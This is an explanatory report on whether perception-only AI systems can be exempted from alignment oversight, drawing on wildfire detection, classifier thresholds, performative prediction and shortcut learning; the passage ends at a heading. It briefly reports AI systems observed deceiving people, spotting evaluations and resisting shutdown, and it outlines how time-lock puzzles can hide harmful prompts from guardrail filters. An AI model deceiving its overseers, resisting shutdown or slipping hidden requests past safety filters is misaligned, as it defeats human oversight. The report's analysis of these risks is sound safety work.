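# Can perception-only AI systems safely be exempted from alignment oversight?

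## What is a perception-only AI system, and what would exempting it mean?

A perception-only AI system outputs only a label, a score, a match or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents an input), and triggers nothing by itself. Examples include programs that mark possible tumours on a scan, compare a face with a passport photo or score a benefit claim for likely fraud, as long as a person or other software takes the next step. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, concerns agents that write and run code, send messages or control machines. The argument for exempting perception-only systems is that they cannot take such actions. Whether it holds depends on how people and other software use the output, and on what the exemption would mean in practice.

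### From sensor to act

California's wildfire cameras are a convenient example. ALERTCalifornia, run by the University of California, San Diego, had 1,211 cameras on peaks and towers by September 2025, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* (2025). Each camera turns full circle every two minutes, taking twelve photographs, and software from DigitalPath checks them for smoke. When the software detects smoke, it draws a red box around the place and shows how certain the detection is as a percentage, according to Route Fifty's *As wildfires burn throughout the West, officials are turning to AI* (2024). Trained staff then look at the picture and send crews if they agree that it is a fire. One July night, an alert came in at 2:33 a.m. for a spot near Auburn, in the Sierra foothills, when nobody had called 911. The local command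 centre verified the alert and sent engines, and the crews put the fire out before it spread beyond a patch thirty feet square.

The whole chain is called a pipeline. The camera is the sensor. The model is the trained network that turns a photograph into a score, here the percentage beside the red box. The threshold is the score above which an output counts as a detection. The decision rule fixes what people or software do with a detection. Here, a dispatcher checks it and sends a crew if it is real. The act is the engines leaving the station. Actuation means carrying out an act, such as braking a car, denying a benefit or firing a weapon. ALERTCalifornia's cameras don't dispatch engines or aircraft themselves but send a message to people who can.

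Each stage can fail even when the others work. A fire at the bottom of a canyon goes unreported because no camera has a line of sight to it, and a better model would not help. The DigitalPath software sometimes confuses dust storms and clouds with smoke, which is a failure of the model. A tired dispatcher could dismiss a correct alert.

The pipeline appears to be useful. In 2024, the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in the jurisdiction of CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, including 636 before anyone phoned. CAL FIRE's page *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* now lists more than 1,300 cameras and a total of 3,600 fires detected, over half of them before a 911 report. These figures count only successes. Anyone deciding how much checking the software needs would also want to know how many alerts the dispatchers dismissed.

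### How a classifier produces a score

A classifier assigns an input to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. In a typical neural network, the last layer computes one number per category, and a formula called softmax converts these into positive scores that add up to one. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If the last layer computes 2 for smoke, 1 for cloud and 0 for dust from a photograph, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model labels the photograph "smoke", but the scores don't determine whether 0.67 is high enough to wake a dispatcher.

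*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem, predicting probabilities, and a decision problem, choosing what to do based on them. For example, a person might predict the chance of rain tomorrow and then decide whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library uses a probability cutoff of 0.5, which the documentation warns may not suit the task.

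The same confidence threshold can produce very different miss rates in different detectors. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two publicly available detectors, both small enough for cheap low-power devices, on the 4,306 test images from the public D-Fire collection. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. The rates differed because a detector's confidence score is not a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such images contain a fire, and it may not mean the same thing in two different models. To hold misses to 5%, one detector needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the other about 0.42. Stricter limits on misses also led to more false alarms. At the 5% target, between 1.2% and 3.0% of harmless images set off an alarm, depending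 on the detector and the scoring rule; at a 1% target, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%. Who should choose between missed fires and false alarms is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of harm.

A detector of this kind outputs boxes, often several to an image, each with its own confidence, so a further step must turn them into a single yes or no for the alarm. The simplest rule takes the highest confidence among the boxes. Another, called noisy-OR, lets weak boxes add up by multiplying together the chances that each of the top three boxes is wrong and subtracting the product from one. Three boxes at 0.3 each give a score of 0.3 under the first rule and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.66, under noisy-OR. With a threshold of 0.5, only noisy-OR triggers the alarm. When Sandireddy switched the weaker detector from the first rule to noisy-OR, its misses at that threshold fell from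 17.3% to 7.6%, while false alarms rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. The switch took a few lines of ordinary code, which nobody would call AI, and left the model's parameters unchanged.

### How an embedding produces a match

Some perception systems have no fixed list of categories. A face matcher, for example, cannot have a category for every person, so it turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of inputs the model treats as similar close together. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

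Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. It is calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, three photographs might have embeddings A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (1, 0). All three have length one, so the division changes nothing.

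- A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- A and C: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- B and C: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

At a threshold of 0.9, A matches B but not C. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.75, A matches both, but B and C still do not match each other. Identity works differently, because if A is the same person as both B and C, then B and C are also the same person. A "match" therefore means that two vectors lie within a chosen distance of each other, and the user makes the further inference that "this is the same man."

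### Where the boundary blurs

The definition is clean, but many real products sit awkwardly on its edge.

A ranking is one such case. Suppose a model ranks 500 fraud referrals and an investigator has time for only the first 50. The model outputs only scores and nobody has set a threshold, but the investigator's limited time creates a cutoff after the fiftieth case. The ranking still counts as perception-only because it triggers nothing by itself, but it comes close to deciding who gets investigated.

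Models that describe images in words are harder to classify. *AI4Fire* (2026), an evaluation of general-purpose language models on wildfire tasks, included a smoke-detection test with 224 camera frames, half of them showing smoke. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, detected 51% to 64% of the smoky frames when given the frame alone, and 55% to 74% when also given a reference frame. The test used the models only as classifiers, taking a yes or no answer for each frame. But with a different prompt, the same model can write "smoke behind the ridge, evacuate the campsite", which is a recommendation, and with access to a telephone line it can place the call. A label like "perception-only" can therefore apply only to a particular use of such a model.

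*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire module that connects an off-the-shelf detector directly to an alarm. A detection box must score at least 0.40 for fire or 0.55 for smoke. The smoke threshold is higher because grey surfaces, clouds and steam are often mistaken for smoke. The box must also fill a plausible share of the frame, pass a colour check and persist over several consecutive frames. If it passes every check, the software raises the alarm, unless it has recently done so for the same spot. By the definition above, the detector is perception-only, but the module as a whole is not.

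Even ALERTCalifornia is not strictly perception-only. During the 2023 pilot, a battalion chief told reporters that a camera had found an anomaly, stopped turning and zoomed in, according to CBS News' *Cal Fire scores successes using A.I. to spot wildfires*. Moving the camera is a small action, but it changes what the system photographs next. Detections also trigger text messages and robocalls to staff, and once a fire is confirmed, another AI tool automatically simulates how it might spread, as Government Technology reported in a separate article.

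Whether a system counts as perception-only depends largely on where one draws its boundary. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions in the documents from governments and other institutions were often unclear or inconsistent, especially about where a "model" ends and a "system" begins. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Companies have an interest in where that line falls. When regulators argued that the face-search company Clearview AI was violating privacy rights, Clearview replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of embeddings it searched.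 Clearview continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case doesn't show that Clearview's argument worked. But almost any product that acts contains a part that only perceives, and the case suggests that makers could point to that part to claim an exemption. This report covers the EU AI Act's legal definition of an AI system alongside the Act's risk tiers.

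### Misaligned perception and random error

Here, alignment oversight means testing, documenting, monitoring and correcting a system so that what it has learned to do matches what it is meant to do. For a smoke detector, this is fairly mundane work, such as correcting false alarms. The DigitalPath software used to report steam from the Geysers, a geothermal field in Sonoma County, as smoke until it was trained not to. Staff can mark a false alert as dust, and those corrections feed back into the model.

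Such work looks for misaligned perception, which occurs when a model's outputs systematically track something other than what its users take them to mean. For example, a dispatcher takes "smoke, 85%" to mean that something is burning. If the score actually rises with any pale, drifting plume, it doesn't mean what the dispatcher thinks it means, even though the two meanings coincide on most days. This definition leaves open whether such a system could also have goals.

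Taking more pictures helps with random errors, but not with errors the detector repeats whenever it sees the same thing. If a detector misses smoke in one frame out of ten, purely by chance and independently each time, the probability that it misses three frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so more pictures nearly eliminate the problem. A detector that misses one plume in ten because it never learned to detect thin smoke against haze has the same overall miss rate, but the second and third frames show the same thin smoke, and it misses the plume again. Requiring a detection to persist over several frames also removes false alarms caused by a flicker of sensor noise, but not those caused by a column of geothermal steam, which stays in view from frame to frame.

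Engineers who study uncertainty make a similar distinction. In *Surveying Uncertainty Representation*, Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers describe uncertainty in machines that join software to physical processes, such as self-driving cars. One scheme they adopt separates random uncertainty, which has no discernible pattern, from systematic uncertainty, which follows a predictable one. They also warn that uncertainty in one component can spread through the rest of the system. They found no framework that distinguished autonomous components from non-autonomous ones, and they want one because the two kinds bring different uncertainties and require different methods. This is a reason to examine perceiving components differently from acting ones, but not to leave them unexamined.

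It can be hard to tell whether a detector is misaligned or its task is just difficult. When Sandireddy set thresholds to catch 95% of all fire and smoke images, both detectors caught over 99% of the images that showed fire and smoke together but only about 92% and 91% of those with smoke alone. The 95% average hides this shortfall, which matters for early warning because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. These misses could simply mean that thin smoke is hard to detect. The false alarms suggest misalignment more strongly, because forest fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom all scored high, as one would expect if the scores partly track haze and glow. Some of the worst misses scored 0.00 because the detector produced no box at all, and no choice of threshold can recover those.

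Another "miss" was a white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which the dataset's labellers had marked as smoke. The detector was wrong by the dataset's standard, but a fire chief would probably say it was right. Alignment depends on what users need the output to mean, and a benchmark's labels can differ from that.

### Three things an exemption could mean

People who propose to exempt perception systems may have quite different things in mind.

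Exempting a perception-only system could mean one of three things. First, a statute could place it in a lower legal tier with fewer duties, so that the vendor of a smoke detector, for instance, would not have to document its training data or register the product. Second, evaluators could keep measuring the system's accuracy but skip the tests for learned goals that they run on advanced agents, such as whether a model behaves differently when it is being observed. Third, without any regulator involved, the developer or the agency buying the tool could give it a lighter internal review than it would give to software that acts, perhaps with a shorter trial and no error log.

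A system can be exempted from one of these kinds of oversight without being exempted from the others. Someone can think it absurd to search a smoke detector for hidden aims and still want the law to require its maker to test it in fog. A fire agency can thoroughly test a product that the law barely regulates. Mistakes also differ in how far their harm spreads. If a system is placed in too low a legal tier, every buyer may lack the documents needed to notice a fault, whereas a careless internal review does harm mostly where that one organisation uses the tool. An argument for one exemption may therefore not support the others. For example, showing that a smoke detector has no goals would not show that it can tell steam from smoke.

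All three exemptions rest on the fact that the system takes no actions. The question is whether that fact justifies any of them and, if not, which other facts about a system and its pipeline would.

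## Can a system that only perceives be misaligned?

A perception-only system could be misaligned in two ways. It could have a goal and distort its scores to achieve that goal, or it could have no goal but produce scores that track the wrong thing. The strongest argument for exemption concerns the first kind of misalignment and starts from how developers train these systems.

The smoke classifier gave a photograph a score of 0.67 for "smoke". If the photograph does show smoke, a common training method assigns a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that score, about 0.40. A score of 0.90 would have reduced the penalty to about 0.11. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset, while the photographs and their labels stay the same. The calculation does not include whether a dispatcher would believe the score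 or whether a hill would burn. Manipulating dispatchers would not lower a model's penalty, so training does not favour models that do it.

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, which gives it a reason to change the world. If dangerous goals come from such rewards, a classifier trained on a fixed dataset should not have them.

### Oracles and tools

Early versions of this argument concerned much more powerful systems. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered an "oracle AI", which only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. One reason is that answers influence people. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, argued that most oracles would be motivated to manipulate their users through their answers. For example, if developers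 reward an oracle whenever its forecast comes true, it would be rewarded for predicting a bank run even if the prediction caused the run.

An oracle of this kind has something to gain, but Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that software need not have goals at all. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that worried about superintelligent AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than a person can but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. The forum post *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then explains the result to a user, whereas the agent carries out the action. By these definitions a smoke detector isn't even a tool, because it doesn't compare actions.

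Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems confined to tasks such as classification and prediction would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. This suggests that owners will keep finding reasons to let classifiers trigger actions, as in the surveillance module that connects a fire detector directly to an alarm, though it doesn't show that a classifier will develop goals. Gwern's expectation has held up well for general-purpose AI, where the leading companies now build agents. A classifier that is exempt from oversight could therefore become part of an automated system within a year and still be exempt.

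### From Scientist AI to the disinterested predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very capable "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could help human scientists, support research on safer AI, or serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm.

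Under the proposal, developers would guard against hidden influence by keeping the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. They could also ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or affects nothing. An election forecast made this way would leave out the forecast's own effect on voters.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a partly formal safety argument. A predictor is "disinterested" if it has no preference about which outcomes its predictions bring about. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that had already been built. Bengio and colleagues instead want to use a method they call consequence-invariant training to make the predictor very unlikely to acquire preferences.

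1. Software sorts the raw material into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Most other material becomes a record that somebody said something, with a source and a date. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company's claim that its product is safe enters the data only as evidence that the company made the claim.
2. Developers freeze the dataset and choose a prior, meaning the probabilities they give to possible explanations before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data.
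3. Training penalises the predictor for departing from the posterior. The penalty is zero only when the two agree.
4. The predictor also learns to answer questions about the effects of its own outputs, such as how a market would react to a published price forecast. These effects are only something to predict, and no training signal flows back through the published forecast.
5. Developers choose the final version using the frozen data alone. They may not try several versions in the field and keep the one with the best results. Anything they observe after deployment can enter only a larger dataset for a later training run.

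The central rule is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically, as a symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, training must not favour a predictor that leads to one over a predictor that leads to the other. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, within the limits of one quarter and three quarters. The predictor could therefore steer the marker while making only correct forecasts.

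To drive the marker towards +5, the predictor would have to push right from both 3 and −3. But left and right are interchangeable in this small world, so a predictor that respects the symmetry and pushes right at 3 must push left equally hard at −3, and therefore cannot drive the marker towards +5 from both positions. It can still drive the marker towards 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

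They also acknowledge that the symmetry is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour alone. A developer who claimed an exemption on these grounds would therefore have to show outsiders how the training worked, including how the team chose the final version, which is already a form of oversight.

### What the safety argument needs

Removing the incentive to steer doesn't guarantee safety, because training could still produce a harmful predictor by accident. The main theorem puts a limit on that probability:

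probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. These numbers are made up, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If each wrong approval had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, but this calculation does, and errors in a trained model often share a cause, as when a detector repeatedly misses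 thin smoke. Such errors can occur together without any scheming. The calculation therefore shows why deliberate sabotage is unlikely to arise by chance, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary errors occur together.

The whole argument needs several conditions to hold:

- Nobody has picked the data or the prior to push deployment towards a harmful outcome.
- The training objective, the updates and the choice of final version all ignore the consequences of deployment.
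- Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss, and training does not make them much more common.
- A perfect predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough over the whole deployment, and not just one answer at a time.
- The code around the predictor, which decides what to release, follows explicit rules that people audit.

The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, interactions among several predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For narrow perception systems, such mistakes are the most important omission. Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't cover the most obvious way a smoke detector can do harm, which is to miss a wildfire through a single mistake.

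Proponents of a disinterested predictor would still supervise it. Lu and Bengio treat it as one part of a larger system with access controls, independent checks, monitoring and human approval for some decisions. In their example, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new vulnerability. Other software compares those estimates with safety thresholds before the agent can act.

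### When a prediction changes what it predicts

The simple case for exemption assumes that the data do not change while the model learns. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), machine learning theory made the same assumption until recently, although economists had studied predictions that affect their own outcomes for decades.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, which it calls "performative." For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

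Suppose the number of defaults per hundred loans averages 10 plus half the model's last prediction. The bank starts with a model that predicts 0, and 10 borrowers default. After retraining on those results, the model predicts 10. Interest rates rise in response, and 15 borrowers default. The next version predicts 15, which leads to an average of 17.5 defaults, and the one after that predicts 17.5, which leads to 18.75. Each retraining halves the gap between the prediction and 20. The process settles at 20 because a prediction of 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 defaults.

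At that point the model correctly predicts 20 defaults. But if the bank had kept acting on a prediction of 0, only 10 borrowers would have defaulted. Half of the defaults therefore come from the loop, and comparing predictions with outcomes could not reveal this. No training run rewarded the model for causing defaults. The Scientist AI proposal suggests asking for a prediction about a world without the model. That prediction would be 10, but once the bank acted on it, 15 borrowers would default.

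Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model's parameters change. γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, so when γ is high, the loss rises sharply away from a single best model. β is the upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. The gap halves because ε is 0.5.

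When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If defaults averaged 10 plus the last prediction, the model would predict 10, 20, 30 and so on until every customer defaulted. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. Suppose a road's delay in minutes is 10 minus the predicted delay, because drivers avoid roads with bad forecasts. A forecast of 0 attracts traffic and produces a delay of 10, so the retrained model forecasts 10. Drivers then avoid the road, the delay falls to 0, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever.

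*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. On the imaginary road, pooling the delays of 10 and 0 gives a forecast of 5, which turns out to be correct.

However, retraining can converge on a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the convergence condition holds but retraining leads to the model with the greatest error on the data it produces.

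A developer could avoid this by choosing whichever version has the smallest error after deployment, but that can favor a version that exaggerates its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 0.5. Retraining settles on a prediction of 0.625, which matches the actual chance of heads. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is about 0.667, but the chance of heads is then about 0.633. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

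A team that tests several versions of a system in use and keeps the most accurate one can unintentionally reward versions for influencing the world. Consequence-invariant training forbids this selection, but the rule could be easy to break by accident because choosing the version that performs best in the field looks like good practice.

### Which classifiers learn from their own effects

Whether a particular classifier is in such a loop depends mostly on where the labels for its next version come from.

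Credit models are the clearest candidates. Their scores affect interest rates, and rejected applicants never produce a repayment record. Applicants also adapt. In a simulation based on a real credit dataset, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants improve their scores by changing features such as how many credit lines they had open, while their chance of repaying stayed the same. Crime forecasts can change where police patrol, which may deter the predicted crimes, and traffic forecasts affect which routes drivers take. Perdomo and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and do not measure the effect in any deployed product, so its size in practice is an open question for each system.

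California's smoke-detection software has a milder feedback loop, because its score can't change whether a photograph contains smoke. But the model is retrained on staff corrections, and staff correct only the alerts they see. A faint plume that scores below the threshold produces no alert, so staff have nothing to correct. Unless someone also adds fires that the software missed and people reported by phone, the new training data will contain many corrected false alarms and few missed fires. Over several rounds of retraining, the software could issue fewer alerts in haze, which would improve its false-alarm record even if it missed more fires.

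Whether a perception system is in a feedback loop depends on how it is used. If a hospital biopsies only the patients its tumour detector flags, then retrains the detector on the results, the detector's outputs affect its own training data. The hospital can avoid this by independently confirming every patient's diagnosis and retraining on all of them. A model that nobody retrains has no loop of this kind, although its outputs can still change the outcomes it predicts.

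Periodic retraining does not by itself break the rules of consequence-invariant training, because Bengio and colleagues allow a new dataset to include later observations. Each run can follow the rules while the classifier drifts over successive runs, as the bank's did. But the simpler claim that a classifier gets no feedback from the effects of its outputs does not hold under retraining.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys retraining methods that aim for stability, including one also designed to protect under-represented groups. But a developer has to notice the loop before choosing a method, and noticing it requires records of how people used the outputs and which cases received labels. An exemption that removed those records would make the loop harder to find.

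### Classifiers as safeguards

Some classifiers screen the inputs or outputs of another AI system and flag dangerous content. These filters take no action themselves, but whether a harmful request gets through may depend on what they flag. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such filters have limits even if they are not misaligned.

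Their main result uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request this way inside a prompt that looks innocent. The language model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. A second result shows that for any language model, there is another of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result assumes a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

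Both results rest on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, and they show that such models exist, not that today's models are like this. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. The proofs don't estimate how often real filters fail, and a filter that catches most ordinary misuse can still be useful. They also have little bearing on a smoke detector, whose input isn't encrypted. But they do show that no external filter that uses little compute can reliably protect every possible model.

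Ball and colleagues apply this to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail checking it must be just as capable. One possible answer is that people want a system that acts, and the predictor is designed not to act on its own. But the objection about hidden prompts still holds, and the guarantee in the 2026 safety argument does not cover hostile inputs. A safeguard classifier with no goals can still be unsafe to rely on, so it needs testing against people trying to fool it.

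### Goals and misreadings

Researchers have observed AI systems deceiving people, recognising when they are being evaluated and resisting shutdown. The experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite for this behaviour used language models and agents built on them. These experiments don't show whether narrow classifiers that score photographs or benefit claims have goals.

In theory, a network could learn to search internally for outputs that serve some aim, even though nobody trained it to. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors to do serious harm, and that it would struggle to follow a long plan if it had no memory between queries. A classifier that scores each photograph separately has no such memory. These arguments would not apply in the same way to a camera system trained on the results of its own movements.

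Bengio and colleagues trace unintended goals largely to training models to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives, and to rewarding them for answers that human raters like. A smoke detector trained only on labelled photographs has been through neither process, but the AI4Fire evaluation used several general-purpose language models as smoke classifiers, and such models have typically been through both. A yes-or-no answer about a photograph looks the same from either kind of model. Any exemption from tests for hidden goals should therefore depend on how developers trained and selected the model, not just on the form of its output.

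Skipping tests for hidden goals seems reasonable for a small classifier trained once on fixed labels. But perception can be misaligned even in a system without goals. A model can learn a shortcut that happens to work on its training photographs, or learn from labels that stand in for something else, and then consistently apply what it learned. When California's smoke-detection software was still mistaking geothermal steam for smoke, a test for hidden goals would not have revealed the problem.

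## How do classifiers and embeddings come to misread the world?

A classifier learns whatever lowers its penalty on the training data, which may not be what its developers intended. To check for this, developers usually set aside part of the data before training, often a fifth, and afterwards count how many of these held-out cases the model gets right. This test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples. It is much less effective at detecting a fault that runs through the whole dataset, because the held-out cases have the same fault.

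### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what users want the model to detect. Researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. *Model Science* (2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by incidental details, such as a copyright tag that appeared in many horse photographs.

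In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a shortcut can inflate a test result. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network on the first two sources together and kept Indiana for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia case above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

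The likely reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. The hospital was therefore a strong predictor of the label, and a separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using nothing about the lungs, had an AUC of 0.861. AUC measures how often a rule ranks a pneumonia X-ray above one without pneumonia, across all such pairs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH, so the rule ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as half right, which brings the total to about 0.86.

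When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. They also built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A network trained with equal rates did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. With a roughly tenfold difference, the held-out score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC of 0.815 there is uncertain, and networks trained on one hospital alone did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on held-out data from their own hospital. Still, the held-out test failed to expose the shortcut and gave its highest score to the network whose training data made the shortcut most useful.

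A more revealing test is to remove the part of the input that ought to matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier used only the silent segments of recordings to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it, and was nearly 100% accurate.

Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on huge collections of tissue images and reused for many diagnostic tasks. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so each image carries traces of the laboratory that made it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured whether an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding more often shared its cancer type or its medical centre. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above one on this "robustness index", meaning that cancer type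 outweighed medical centre. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the medical centre could be predicted from the embeddings of all but one of the models with 93% to 99% accuracy. The summary also reports that in a later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust.

However, the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model may encode which hospital an image came from without using that information, so a readable hospital signal does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut. It also reports that when Kömen and colleagues deliberately tied medical centres to diagnoses, models with more access to such technical cues made more errors. The danger seems to depend on both the embedding and the data developers use to build on it.

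### Labels that stand in for something else

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train on something easier to record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's health costs as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

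A held-out test can't reveal this kind of fault, because the test labels contain the same substitution. Software that predicted costs perfectly would show no errors on the test. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the software's scores with direct signs of illness, which someone first had to collect.

The pneumonia labels were stand-ins too, derived from radiologists' written reports. Curators reviewed the reports in Indiana, and language-processing software classified them at the other two sites. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained that software on 405 hand-labelled reports. A positive label there meant that the software had detected pneumonia in the report, which doesn't always mean the patient had it. Some of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% could therefore come from how each site wrote and processed its reports, but the published data aren't enough to determine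 how much.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a test of models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They did well on held-out X-rays from their original dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did well on X-rays from their original dataset and badly on those from other sources, although the researchers had expected single-region data to contain fewer misleading cues.

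The X-ray models probably failed because their shortcuts stopped working, but a shift can also hurt a model that has learned the right thing. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives one product's results on footage from 2022, when volunteers walked repeatedly past police face recognition cameras on London streets. At the same threshold, the software recognised volunteers on 93% of their passes through Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% of their passes along Oxford Street on another. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, so the results don't show how the software would perform in rain or at night.

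A held-out test misses distribution shift because its cases come from the same source as the training data. Testing at a new site can reveal the shift, but only for conditions like those at that site. Some variation is fairly easy to prepare for. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that, in controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Developers can only add such examples for changes they expect.

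### Unequal errors across groups

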